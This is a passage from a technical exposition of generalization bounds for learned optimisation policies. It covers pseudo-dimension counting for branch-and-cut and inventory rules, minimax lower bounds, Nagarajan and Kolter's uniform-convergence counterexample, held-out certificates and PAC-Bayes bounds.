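The factor 1/λ in the confidence term is unnecessary. A smoothed score is an average of scores between 0 and 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1, whatever λ is. McDiarmid's inequality therefore gives the same confidence term as for unsmoothed scores, 0.012, though the paper doesn't make this calculation. The paper's proof contains a deviation bound without λ, which gives 0.090 here. The 1/λ enters only when the theorem combines this bound with the complexity term under one common factor. For λ below 1, this makes the result looser. For very large λ, the stated bound can't be right, because it tends to zero. All the policies then approach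 the same random policy, whose sample average still has an error of order 1/√n.

With a single net, the complexity term depends on λ only logarithmically. The smoothed score has Lipschitz constant L = 0.4·A·√D/λ, which is 40 in the example, and we can use this L in the net theorem. The table uses a net radius η for which 2Lη = 0.002. The bias is the same as in the two-option example.

| λ | Bias | Confidence term in Theorem 3 | Confidence term from McDiarmid | Net bound on the whole uniform gap |
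|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.078 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 9.0 | 0.012 | 0.086 |
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 90 | 0.012 | 0.092 |

The net bound nearly removes the trade-off between bias and sampling error. The company could set λ to 1/√n = 0.01, and the total error would be of order 1/√n, up to a logarithm, rather than n^(−1/4). This matters because the proof adds up a contribution from every pair of solutions, so the constant C in the bias may be huge. If C were 10^12, a bias of 0.01 would require λ = 10^(−14). The net bound would still be 0.146, but a bound proportional to 1/λ would be useless for any realistic sample.

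A better reason to avoid a tiny λ is that it makes training difficult. With λ = 10^(−14), the smoothed staircase is still flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is as uninformative as it was before smoothing. Aubin-Frankowski and colleagues also analyse a method that searches for the global optimum by evaluating the policy at M parameter vectors. Its guarantee holds only if M is much larger than (1/λ)^d, where d is the number of weights. For λ = 0.1 and ten weights, (1/λ)^d is 10 billion, but the method can handle only a few hundred vectors. In practice they recommend stochastic gradient descent, for which their bound on the optimisation error does not hold.

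Noise can also be added to the decision itself. Guan and Mišić (2022), in *Randomized Policy Optimization for Optimal Stopping*, study problems such as when to exercise a financial option. Their policies stop with a probability that is a smooth function of a weighted sum of features, instead of stopping whenever the sum is positive. Under mild conditions, the best such policy scores as well on the sample as the best deterministic one, because large weights push the probability towards 0 or 1. But large weights also make the score steep again, and their bounds on the Rademacher complexity depend on which weights are allowed. The routing rule behaves the same way, because doubling θ has the same effect on the solver as halving λ. A value of λ therefore means little without a limit on the length of θ.

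### Counting the pieces

Without noise, we can count the distinct policies on a fixed archive, as we did for the stopping rules with ten thresholds. Each instance divides the parameter space into regions on which the solver's choice is constant. Intersecting these regions across all 20,000 instances gives smaller regions, and for any given instance, all θ in the same smaller region lead to the same decision. A union bound over the smaller regions therefore covers every θ, with no transfer error.

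To count the regions, suppose the solver chooses among K solutions for each instance. Which of two solutions it prefers depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of θ, so each pair of solutions gives one flat boundary through the parameter space. The archive has m = N·K(K − 1)/2 such pairs. Cheng and Basu (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming*, use a standard lemma which implies that m weighted sums of d parameters have at most 2·(2em/d)^d different patterns of signs, if m is at least d. With probability at least 1 − δ,

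G ≤ √( (d·log(2em/d) + log 2 + log(2/δ)) / (2n) ).

With ten weights and two routes per instance, the bound is 0.070, slightly less than the 0.074 for a smooth rule with L = 10. With 1,000 solutions per instance, it is 0.107. The number of solutions affects the bound only through its logarithm, but it can be very large in routing problems. If a depot has 50 jobs and each can be followed by any later job or by none, there are up to 50! ≈ 3 × 10^64 plans, and the bound is 0.39. Sampling without replacement reduces it to 0.28.

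This calculation works only for a fixed archive. If an unknown distribution generates the instances, there may be infinitely many instances and infinitely many regions. We then need a measure of the policy class's richness that does not depend on a particular list of instances. The pseudo-dimension of a class of policies is the largest m for which there are m instances, each with its own threshold, such that all 2^m patterns of scores above and below the thresholds occur as θ varies. When the scores are 0 or 1, this is the VC dimension.

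In the example with roadworks, the pseudo-dimension is 1. Each instance has one jump, so m instances create at most m + 1 regions. Two instances therefore create at most three regions, which is too few for all four patterns. In general, m instances can show all 2^m patterns only if there are at least 2^m regions. With ten weights and two routes per instance, the count above allows this for at most 48 instances.

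If the pseudo-dimension is p and scores lie between 0 and 1, the uniform gap for independent draws is at most a constant times √((p + log(1/δ))/n). So any limit on the number of regions that grows more slowly than 2^m gives a bound for future instances.

### Policies inside a solver

Cheng and Basu trace this approach to a 2016 paper by Gupta and Roughgarden on selecting algorithms for a particular application. Balcan and co-authors developed it into a general theory based on the piecewise structure of an algorithm's performance. Much of their work concerns branch-and-cut, the main method for optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers.

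Branch-and-cut first solves the problem without the whole-number requirement. If the solution sends 3.4 vehicles, the solver can branch by splitting the problem into one with at most 3 vehicles and one with at least 4, or it can add a cut, an extra constraint that excludes the fractional solution but no whole-number one. Repeated branching produces a tree of subproblems. At each step the solver chooses a subproblem, a cut or a variable to branch on, usually by picking the option with the highest score. The default cut selector of the solver SCIP, for example, computes a weighted sum of four features, including how far a cut lies from the current solution. Learning a policy here means choosing those weights, and tree size is a common measure of performance.

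In 2018, Balcan and co-authors showed that tree size is piecewise constant in the weights of a linear rule for choosing the branching variable. They extended the analysis in 2021 to cuts and to tuning several kinds of decision at once. In another paper, they found exponentially sharper bounds for scoring rules that depend only on the path from the root to the current subproblem. Those bounds depend on the tree's depth instead of its total size.

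Cheng and Basu's theorem covers scoring functions that are piecewise polynomial in the parameters, including linear rules and ReLU neural networks. They prove it by following one run of the solver.

1. At each state, a parameter vector determines which option has the highest score. This choice depends only on the signs of the differences between the options' scores.
2. With at most ρ options at each step and M steps, the solver can meet at most about ρ^M combinations of a state and an option on each instance.
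3. Within a region where every score is a single polynomial, the lemma on sign patterns limits the number of smaller regions on which all the signs are constant.
4. On each of these smaller regions, the solver makes the same decisions from start to finish on every instance, so the size of each tree is constant.

The number of possible states grows exponentially with M, but the pseudo-dimension bounds depend only on its logarithm. For a linear rule with W weights and one kind of decision, the pseudo-dimension is at most of order W·M·log ρ. With several kinds of decision, log ρ becomes the sum of the logarithms for each kind. This removes a term of order W·log W from an earlier bound by Balcan and co-authors. For a ReLU network with ℓ hidden layers and U units, the pseudo-dimension is at most of order ℓ·W·(M·log ρ + log U).

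These bounds are large for realistic solvers. With ten weights, 100 candidate variables and 1,000 steps, W·M·log ρ is about 46,000, so the bound on the gap is vacuous for 10,000 instances unless the omitted constant is well below 1. Many solvers add most of their cuts before branching, which limits the number of learned decisions. The pseudo-dimension is still of order 270,000 if a network with one layer of 128 units and 1,537 weights makes 25 selections from up to 1,000 cuts and fixed rules make all other decisions.

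The sample-dependent version replaces the worst-case number of states with the number that can occur on the sampled instances. Cheng and Basu bound the empirical Rademacher complexity by applying Massart's bound to the distinct lists of scores on the sample. In their example with 0-1 variables, fixing any variable makes the problem infeasible, so every run ends after one branching. With 100 variables, ten weights and 10,000 instances, their formula and symmetrization bound the expected gap by 0.37 times the range of the score. Using the worst-case number of states for 1,000 steps would give 6.1 times the range.

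Even 0.37 is very loose in this example, since every policy produces the same three-node tree and the true gap is zero. The formula accounts for the number of possible decisions but not for how much they affect the result. The number of states is also hard to obtain. The regions must fix the decisions of all policies at once, so the count has to include every state that some θ could reach on the sampled instances, not only those that one policy visits. For a difficult problem with a large tree, the company could probably only estimate an upper limit on this count.

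### When two parameters are harder to learn than 365

All these bounds grow with the number of parameters, but this number can be misleading. Xie, Ma and Xin (2024), in *VC Theory for Inventory Policies*, study a store that orders stock over T periods. An instance is one whole sequence of demands, which may depend on each other in any way, and the sample is n independent sequences. A policy's cost is its average cost per period for holding stock and keeping customers waiting, plus a fixed cost per order in some versions. Demand does not depend on the policy, so the store can replay every policy on every past sequence.

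Xie and colleagues compare three kinds of policy. In the table, stock includes orders that are still on their way.

| Policy | Parameters | Expected uniform gap, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Base-stock: order up to S in every period | 1 | √(1/n) |
| (s, S): order up to S once stock falls to s or below | 2 | between √(log T/(n·log log T)) and √(log T/n) |
| Varying base-stock: order up to S_t in period t | T | √(1/n) |

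The result for varying levels assumes no fixed ordering cost. Under that assumption, a policy with a separate level for each of 365 days has a gap of the same order as a policy with a single level. The gap for the two-parameter rule grows with T even without a fixed cost.

Performance can jump because a small change in the parameters can have a large effect on later stock. Under an (s, S) rule, a store reorders once demand since the last order has reached Δ = S − s. If customers buy exactly one unit a day, Δ = 3 leads to an order every three days and Δ = 3.01 to one every four. Two stores using these values soon have quite different stock, and the difference persists. By contrast, with varying base-stock levels, changing any of the levels by 0.01 changes the stock on any later day by at most 0.01.

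The lower bound for (s, S) rules uses this sensitivity. Suppose customers buy one unit per period for P − 1 periods, then half a unit, then nothing. If the whole number Δ divides P, demand stops just before the next order would be due, and stock stays half a unit above s. Otherwise, stock ends at least one unit higher. With one sequence at P = 6 and another at P = 10, Δ = 2 leaves stock low on both, Δ = 3 only on the first, Δ = 5 only on the second, and Δ = 7 on neither. Changing one parameter therefore produces all four combinations of low and high stock. Xie and colleagues extend this to more sequences by using products of more primes, and the length T limits how many primes they can multiply.

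A net over the parameters fails here for the same reason as in the two-route example. Xie and colleagues show that, however fine the grid is, the best rule on it is worse than the best (s, S) rule by a fixed amount for some distribution of demand.

Counting regions gives a bound on the pseudo-dimension. On a given demand sequence, the order dates change only when Δ passes the total demand of one of the T(T + 1)/2 unbroken runs of periods. For fixed order dates, the cost is a convex function of S, so the values of S with a cost below a given threshold form an interval. For a given threshold, each sequence therefore divides the plane of Δ and S into on the order of T² rectangles, and the pseudo-dimension is of order log T. With explicit constants, this count gives a pseudo-dimension of at most 19 for 50 periods and 26 for 365.

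The pseudo-dimension is also misleading for varying base-stock levels, because it grows in proportion to T although the gap does not. Suppose a store sells fresh milk that lasts only one day. Unsold milk costs the store nothing, and each missing unit costs 1. In the i-th of T demand sequences, customers want one unit on day i and nothing on the other days. By setting each day's level to 0 or 1, the store can choose separately for each sequence whether its average cost is 1/T or 0. All 2^T patterns are possible, so the pseudo-dimension is at least T, however small the difference between the two costs, which is only about 0.003 for T = 365.

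For milk, each level affects only the cost of its own day, so the largest gap in average cost is at most the average of the T daily gaps. Each daily gap involves one parameter and is of order 1/√n, so this simple argument gives the right order for the average too. When stock keeps, one day's level can also affect the costs of later days. For this case, Xie and colleagues use the fat-shattering dimension, which counts a pattern only if every score is at least γ from its threshold. They show that for the stock level in any period, this dimension is at most 2/γ + 1, however many levels came before, if stock is scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

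The growth with T is slow, since going from 50 periods to 365 raises √(log T) by only 23%. The lower bound concerns the uniform gap, not the loss of the trained policy. Xie and colleagues leave open whether a different kind of proof could avoid the dependence on T for that loss.

The effect was milder in simulations by Xie and colleagues. The varying levels have many more parameters than the (s, S) rules, and their gap was comparable rather than much smaller. Xie and colleagues also measured how much data each class needs before it outperforms a single base-stock level on new demand sequences, and the (s, S) rules needed more than the varying levels. The gap only partly explains this difference, because the two tests used different settings, one with a fixed cost per order and one with demand that changed over time. The amount of data a richer class needs to outperform the single level also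 depends on how much better its best policy is.

In another simulation, Xie and colleagues compared a base-stock policy with an arbitrary function from the current stock to the order size. When customers waited for missing goods, a base-stock policy was optimal, and the store needed much less data to learn it. When customers left instead, only the arbitrary function could represent the optimal policy, but the base-stock policy still performed better on small samples.

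## Constructions that show what uniform bounds cannot do

A large upper bound on the gap may mean that the gap can actually be large, or only that the proof is weak. We can find out which by constructing a population and calculating the gap exactly.

### A population with hidden answers

Suppose each of the 20,000 instances has two routes, north and south, and a fair coin toss determined which is right. A policy scores 1 for the right route and 0 for the wrong one. The company trains on 10,000 distinct instances, and its policy can store a separate answer for each.

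As in Seldin's birthday example, the trained policy scores 1 on the sample but can only guess the other answers. It averages about 1/2 on the unsampled instances (within 0.014, with 95% probability), so its population average is about 3/4 and its gap is about 1/4. The uniform gap is twice as large because the class also contains a policy that is right on the sample and wrong everywhere else.

So at this sample size, no bound that holds for this class on every population can be much below 1/4. But the gap is large because of the coin tosses as well as the class. If the right route depended on traffic in some regular way, the same class would contain a policy that does well on both halves, and a training method might find it.

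The net theorem also works in reverse, as a limit on memorisation. Suppose policy θ has ten parameters and picks north on instance x with probability g(θ, x), which has Lipschitz constant 10. Its performance is g(θ, x) if north is right and 1 − g(θ, x) if south is right. Before the coins are tossed, every θ has an expected performance of exactly 1/2, so the whole archive is now a random sample of 20,000 tosses. Hoeffding's inequality and a union over the net give, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every θ,

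F(θ) ≤ 1/2 + √( (d·log(1 + 2R/η) + log(1/δ)) / (2N) ) + Lη.

The transfer cost appears only once because the expected performance is the same for all θ. At η = 0.0001, the right-hand side is 0.552. With probability at least 95% over the coin tosses, even a training method that sees all 20,000 answers cannot find a ten-parameter policy that scores higher.

Random signs lead to the same conclusion. Let σᵢ be +1 if north is right on instance i and −1 otherwise. Performance on instance i is 1/2 + σᵢ·(g(θ, xᵢ) − 1/2), so the expected score of the best policy on the archive is 1/2 plus the Rademacher complexity of g, defined without absolute values. If g applies a curve of slope at most 10 to a weighted sum of features, where the feature vector has length at most 1 and the weights lie in the unit ball, this complexity is at most 10/√20,000 ≈ 0.07. The best policy's expected score is then at most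 about 0.57, even with a million weights.

So if a ten-parameter policy scores 0.9 on the real archive, memorisation cannot explain the score, and the orders must contain a pattern that the parameters can express. If the bound for a class is vacuous, a high score does not rule out memorisation in this way. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) cites experiments in which deep networks of the kind used in practice easily fitted random data. Such networks can memorise, but they do not necessarily rely on memory when the data contain a pattern.

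### The best guarantee any training method can have

The same idea with slightly biased coins gives the standard lower bound of order √(d/n). Suppose there are d equally common kinds of instance. For each kind, north is right on a share 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε of the instances, with equal probability. The best policy picks the more frequent answer for each kind. Each wrong choice lowers the share of correct answers on that kind by 2ε.

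A sample of n independent draws contains about n/d instances of each kind, so the observed share of "north" varies by about ½·√(d/n) through chance alone. If ε is far below this, any method picks the wrong route almost half the time but loses little by it. If ε is far above it, mistakes are rare. The hardest value is about 0.38·√(d/n). By the normal approximation, following the majority in the sample then gives the wrong route about 23% of the time, and the expected loss is

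about 0.17·√(d/n).

No method can beat the majority on average over all possible biases, so for every method, at least one set of biases leads to a loss this large.

The ten-parameter class of the running example contains all the policies used in this argument. Each of ten kinds of instance has its own weight θⱼ, and the policy picks north with probability 1/2 + 10θⱼ, cut off at 0 and 1. A weight of ±0.05 makes the choice certain, and ten such weights form a vector of length 0.16, well inside the unit ball. With n = 10,000, the lower bound is 0.0054, while the net theorem guarantees an average loss of at most 0.072. The best possible guarantee for this class is between these two numbers, which differ by a factor of 13.

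Chaining gives upper bounds that match the lower bound up to a constant, while using a single net adds a factor of order √log n to the bound. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) includes the matching upper bound in terms of sample size: a class of VC dimension d has a uniform gap of at most ε once n reaches a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/ε². Athey and Wager's lower bound for treatment rules has the same form.

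If some policy in the class is perfect, the best possible rate improves to d/n. The hard populations then contain about d rare instances, each with probability around 1/n. A sample misses each one with probability about 37%, and the method can only guess the answers for the missed instances.

### Learning curves and their upper envelope

The hardest ε shrinks as n grows, so the lower bound describes a different population at each sample size, but a company faces only one. The table compares the changing population with a fixed one for ten kinds of instance. In the middle column, ε stays at 0.012, the hardest value for n = 10,000.

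| Sample size n | Expected loss with ε = 0.012 | Expected loss with the hardest ε for each n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0097 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.0054 | 0.0054 |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0017 |
| 1,000,000 | below 10^(−15) | 0.0005 |

The middle column is a learning curve, which shows how the loss on one population falls as the sample grows. The last column is the upper envelope of all such curves. Haussler, in *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework*, points out that no experiment can observe this envelope, because an experiment uses a single distribution.

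A uniform bound and the learning curve for a fixed distribution can have very different shapes. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) study classification problems in which the class contains rules with arbitrarily small error. They let the constants in a rate depend on the distribution and prove that, apart from trivial classes, only three optimal rates are possible: exponential, 1/n and arbitrarily slow.

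For every finite class of rules, the probability that some imperfect rule fits all n instances decreases at least exponentially in n. If the class has M rules and their smallest nonzero error is e, this probability is at most M·(1 − e)ⁿ, by the union bound. For M = 1,000 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.04 at n = 1,000 and 0.000002 at n = 2,000.

A similar contrast appears for a one-parameter policy whose score jumps. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who posts a price and earns it if the buyer values the item at least that highly. The usual worst-case lower bounds use a sequence of distributions with only two possible values each, but for any one of these distributions the loss falls exponentially. If values are bounded but otherwise arbitrary, the loss eventually falls faster than 1/√n on each distribution, but no specific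 faster rate holds for all of them. If values are multiples of a cent and some price attains the maximum revenue, the rate is almost exponential.

In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues bound whole learning curves for finite classes that contain a perfect rule. The usual union bound treats every rule with an error above e as if its error were exactly e. Haussler and colleagues instead group rules with the same error into "error shells". If Qⱼ rules have error eⱼ, the expected number of them that fit a whole sample of size n is Qⱼ·(1 − eⱼ)ⁿ. A large shell matters only if its error is small enough for many of its rules to fit the sample.

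One example is a linear classifier whose weights are all +1 or −1, with inputs distributed equally in all directions. Most wrong rules disagree with the right one on about half the inputs, so examples eliminate them quickly, and few rules have small errors. In the limit of many weights, the bound on the error drops suddenly to zero when the number of examples reaches 1.448 times the number of weights. For 10,000 weights, this is about 14,500 examples, while the usual union bound requires about 1.1 million because it allows for 2^10,000 rules that all have the smallest nonzero error.

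The learning curve also depends on the right answers. Suppose each rule says "yes" only when every feature on its list is present, and each feature is present in a random half of the inputs. If the right answer is always "yes", each example rules out about half of the remaining features, so about ten examples are enough for 1,000 features. If the right answer is always "no", Haussler and colleagues' bound on the error falls only gradually.

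The company cannot use these faster curves as guarantees unless it knows enough about its population. The size of an error shell depends on the true errors, and the constants in an exponential rate may be so poor that the fast decline begins only after millions of instances.

### Nagarajan and Kolter's construction

We can try to tighten a uniform bound by leaving out policies that training never produces on the population in question. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, construct an example in which this does not help, however many we leave out.

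The correct answer y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each input has two groups of features:

- a few signal features, x₁ = 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n
- D noise features x₂, which are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 32/D, so the squared length of x₂ is about 32

The policy answers according to the sign of the weighted sum w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example. The result is

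w₁ = 2n·u and w₂ = y₁x₂⁽¹⁾ + … + yₙx₂⁽ⁿ⁾,

where x₂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the noise in the i-th training input. The signal weights point in the right direction, and the noise weights are a sum of the noise in the sample.

An answer is right when y times the weighted sum is positive. The table shows the two parts of this product for n = 10,000 and D = 10 million, with the noise given as one standard deviation.

| Input | Signal part | Noise part | Answer |
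|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | 0 ± 1 | wrong about 0.004% of the time |
| Training input | 4 | 32 ± 1 | right |
| Training input with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | wrong |

The noise in a new input is almost unrelated to w₂ and has little effect. The noise in a training input contributed to w₂, so it adds its squared length, 32, to the total. Reversing that noise subtracts 32 instead, which outweighs the signal.

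The tightest possible two-sided uniform bound needs to cover only a collection of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ, and only the policies that training produces from those samples. Whichever collection is chosen, the bound must be at least as large as the gap for every one of these policies on every sample in the collection.

1. Let S be a random sample and S′ the same sample with all its noise reversed. The normal distribution is symmetric, so S′ has the same distribution as S.
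2. S lies outside the collection with probability at most 0.05, and so does S′. The policy trained on S almost always has a true performance above 0.999 and almost always gets every input in S′ wrong. All four conditions therefore hold together with a probability of about 0.9 or more, so at least one such pair exists.
3. For this pair, the policy trained on S belongs to the reduced class, and S′ belongs to the collection. The policy's true performance is above 0.999 and its average on S′ is 0, so the bound is above 0.999.

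Excluding 5% of samples does not help, because every sample is the reversed version of another. A bound based on the length of the weight vector also fails, because that length is about 6√n and the usual bound divides it by √n, so the result does not shrink as n grows.

Nagarajan and Kolter also tested a neural network on data without separate noise features. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell the spheres apart. It had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units and was trained on samples of about 4,000 to 65,000 inputs. The error on new inputs fell roughly like 1/√n. But when they moved each training input to the nearest point on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved input. They conjecture that large networks often learn a simple overall rule with tiny irregularities around the training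 inputs. This experiment supports the conjecture for one artificial task. They do not rule out that uniform bounds work when training explicitly penalises large weights.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* addresses an apparent conflict between the construction and the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. The theorem concerns all distributions, whereas the construction concerns one training method on one distribution at each sample size n. The distribution changes with n, as in the minimax argument. If D stayed fixed, the ordinary bound for linear classifiers would become small once n was much larger than D.

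The construction also requires a population much larger than the sample. Suppose the company samples half of its archive of N instances without replacement, and every policy that training can produce has a true performance of at least 1 − ε. The shortfalls from a perfect score add up to at most εN over the archive, so no such sample can have an average shortfall above 2ε. The gap between a policy's performance on the sample and on the archive is at most ε in either direction. The failure can therefore affect bounds for future instances but not for this archive.

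### One-sided bounds and surrogates

The large gap in the construction is harmless because the policy does badly on one sample and well on the population, while the company worries about the opposite. The company's guarantee for the trained policy, F(θ̂) ≥ Fₙ(θ̂) − ε, only requires a limit on how far the sample average can exceed the true average. Every policy in the reduced class is nearly perfect, so its sample average can't be much higher than its true average.

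This reply is correct but partly circular, since it assumes the policies are nearly perfect, which the bound was supposed to prove. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to one-sided bounds. They add that existing techniques are hard to make one-sided, and that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated as one-sided, are nearly vacuous here.

A simpler example by Negrea and colleagues shows why the direction matters. Inputs are strings of 40 random bits, and the right answer depends on whether more than half the bits are 1. The trained rule is wrong only on inputs that are not in the sample but whose exact opposites (every bit flipped) are. With 10,000 training inputs, its true error is at most 10,000/2^40, or about 10^(−8). But the rule trained on the opposite inputs is wrong on every input in the actual sample, and the expected uniform gap is above 0.9999.

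Rademacher complexity uses random signs, so it does not separate rules that score higher on the sample than on the population from rules that score lower. For any chosen part of the sample, training on a suitable mixture of the sampled inputs and their opposites gives a rule that is right on that part and wrong on the rest. The Rademacher complexity is therefore about 1/2, and symmetrization gives a vacuous bound of about 1, although no rule in the class scores more than 10^(−8) higher on a sample than on the population.

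Negrea and colleagues suggest applying the uniform bound to a surrogate policy Q that behaves much like the trained one but depends less on the sample. The gap is the sum of three differences:

Fₙ(θ̂) − F(θ̂) = [Fₙ(θ̂) − Fₙ(Q)] + [Fₙ(Q) − F(Q)] + [F(Q) − F(θ̂)].

Only the middle one needs a uniform bound. In the bit example, the surrogate replaces the first k bits of every training input with new random bits and averages over the rules that training would then produce. This leaves the expected true performance unchanged and adds at most about 10^(−8) to the expected error on the sample. But on the opposite inputs, the expected error falls from almost 1 to about 2^(−k). The resulting bound on the expected gap is 0.07 for k = 20 and 0.00005 for k = 30.

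With k = 40 the surrogate no longer depends on the sample, and the equation only restates the original gap, the kind of tautology Negrea and colleagues warn about. A surrogate is useful only if we can bound the first and last differences by some other argument. In another of their examples, linear regression with more features than observations, the surrogate is the model that training would produce from noiseless labels. Under suitable conditions, its uniform gap vanishes and its true error approaches that of the trained model. The two models' errors on the sample still differ, because the trained model fits the noisy labels exactly and the surrogate does not, so uniform convergence explains only part of the result.

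Nagarajan and Kolter considered a surrogate for their own example, the classifier with w₂ set to zero. It has few parameters and a useful bound, but they object that this does not fully explain why the original classifier works. The objection is partly justified if the goal is to explain deep learning. It does not apply to a company that only wants a guarantee and can use the surrogate as its policy.

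### Bounds that use only the sample and the trained policy

Many bounds depend on the sample, the trained policy and the class, but not on how training chose the policy. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that no such bound can be tight for all methods and populations when the class is large. The population with hidden answers shows why. Consider two training methods:

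- One uses prior knowledge that happens to be exactly right, and always returns the policy with all 20,000 correct answers. Its true performance is 1.
- The other stores the 10,000 answers in the sample and guesses the rest. Its true performance is about 3/4.

In both cases the policy fits the sample perfectly, and its other answers look like fair coin tosses. The sample and policy have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no formula based on them can distinguish the cases. Any estimate of true performance based on them must therefore be wrong by at least about 1/8 in one of the cases, at least half the time.

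Gastpar and colleagues prove this for independent draws and every class of large VC dimension d, when n is at most d/2. They argue that the theorem covers many VC, Rademacher and norm-based bounds for large networks, but acknowledge that others may disagree about which bounds it covers. Held-out instances avoid the problem because they provide information that is in neither the sample nor the policy.

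Knowing the training method helps in estimating a rule's error, but not always. Gastpar and colleagues consider rules that check whether an odd number of bits in some chosen subset are 1. Any two of these rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a trained rule has an error of either 0 or 1/2. Suppose training prefers a particular family of rules whenever one of them fits a small sample. The trained rule then does very well if the right rule is in that family and badly otherwise, but the sample often looks the same in both cases. For deterministic training methods of this kind, if the number of examples is at least six and at most the number of bits, every way of estimating the error is off by at least 1/4 with probability 0.32 on some population.

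The follow-up, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), studies which training methods do allow tight bounds. A method allows a tight bound if it is sufficiently stable, meaning roughly that removing several training instances hardly changes its loss. More generally, whether a tight bound exists depends on how much the true loss still varies across the possible populations once the sample is known. If it varies a lot, even a formula that uses every detail of the training method cannot predict it.

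Gastpar and colleagues also prove a negative result for samples of at most √d/10 instances. For some collection of populations, if a method has a certain preference among the rules that fit the sample, every estimate has an error of at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. When d = 1,000,000, this result applies to samples of up to 100 instances. They leave open what happens when n is much larger than √d but much smaller than d, such as a sample of 10,000 for the same d.

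## Bounds computed for trained policies

### A certificate from held-out instances

The cheapest numerical guarantee for a trained policy comes from held-out instances. Suppose the company draws 1,000 extra instances, keeps them out of training and scores the finished policy on them. The policy does not depend on these instances, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single policy applies. With 95% probability, the held-out average is within

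√( log(2/0.05) / (2 · 1,000) ) ≈ 0.043

of the policy's true performance, however many parameters the policy has. For a network with a million weights, the best net gives a bound of 14 and the held-out bound is still 0.043. For the ten-weight policy, about 340 held-out instances give as tight a bound as the net theorem gets from 10,000.

Policies that rarely fail get a better guarantee from an inequality that Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) quote in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*. It measures how far apart two averages p and q are by

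kl(p‖q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If p is the average on n held-out instances, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average is at least the smallest q for which kl(p‖q) ≤ log(1/δ)/n. For a held-out average of 0.95 on 1,000 instances, this lower bound is 0.931, compared with 0.911 from the one-sided Hoeffding inequality.

A fixed archive reduces the error further. If the company samples without replacement and runs are deterministic, it knows the policy's exact scores on the 10,000 training instances and needs the held-out instances only to estimate the average over the other half of the archive. Serfling's inequality then bounds the error in the population average by 0.020.

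The guarantee weakens if the company uses the same held-out instances to choose between checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training. By the union bound, the error is at most 0.055 for 10 checkpoints, 0.064 for 100 and 0.073 for 1,000. Alternatively, the company can choose a checkpoint using 500 of the instances and certify it with the other 500, which gives a bound of 0.061 for any number of checkpoints. At δ = 0.05, this bound is tighter for more than 40 checkpoints, though the choice is less reliable.

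If training includes the held-out instances, the guarantee no longer holds. In the population with hidden answers, a policy that stores the answers to 11,000 instances, including the 1,000 held-out ones, scores 1 on all of them. The company would conclude that true performance is at least 0.957, but it is about 0.775.

A uniform bound has no such restriction, because the company trains on every instance. This matters most when instances are scarce. With 100 instances and a list of 50 policies, the union bound is 0.195, and the company would have to hold out about half of its instances to get an equally tight bound for one policy. A uniform bound also holds however the company selects a policy and, unlike a held-out score, limits how much better another policy in the class could be than the selected one.

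### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") keep these advantages but replace the size of the parameter space with a measure of how far training has moved the distribution over parameters. Before seeing the sample, the company fixes a prior, which is a probability distribution Q₀ over parameter vectors. Training then produces another distribution Q, called the posterior, and the policy uses a θ drawn from Q. Despite the names, Q does not have to come from Bayes' rule.

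The divergence D(Q‖Q₀) is the expected value, under Q, of the logarithm of Q's density divided by that of Q₀. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and grows as Q concentrates where Q₀ has little probability. Write Fₙ(Q) and F(Q) for the sample and true performance averaged over θ drawn from Q. In the form that Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) use in *PAC-Bayes Control*, the theorem states that for n ≥ 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

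kl( Fₙ(Q) ‖ F(Q) ) ≤ ( D(Q‖Q₀) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Since kl(p‖q) is at least 2(p − q)², this implies

|Fₙ(Q) − F(Q)| ≤ √( (D(Q‖Q₀) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

The proof has four steps.

1. For a fixed θ, the expected value of exp(n·kl(Fₙ(θ)‖F(θ))) is at most 2√n, by a result of Maurer's.
2. Q₀ does not depend on the sample, so the average of this exponential over Q₀ also has expected value at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, this average is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
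3. For any function h of θ and any Q, the average of h under Q is at most D(Q‖Q₀) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(h) under Q₀. We apply this with h = n·kl(Fₙ(θ)‖F(θ)).
4. Because kl is convex, its value at the two averages Fₙ(Q) and F(Q) is at most its average value under Q.

The random event in step 2 does not involve Q, so the bound holds for any Q that training selects. Hoeffding's comparison extends the bound to samples drawn without replacement, because the exponential in step 1 is a convex function of the sample average.

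The bound can be small for a large network because the number of weights does not appear in it directly. Suppose Q₀ and Q are normal distributions centred on the starting weights and the trained weights, with standard deviation s for every weight. Then D(Q‖Q₀) is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2s². If training moves a million weights by a total distance of 0.1 and s is 0.01, the divergence is 50 and the bound for n = 10,000 is 0.054.

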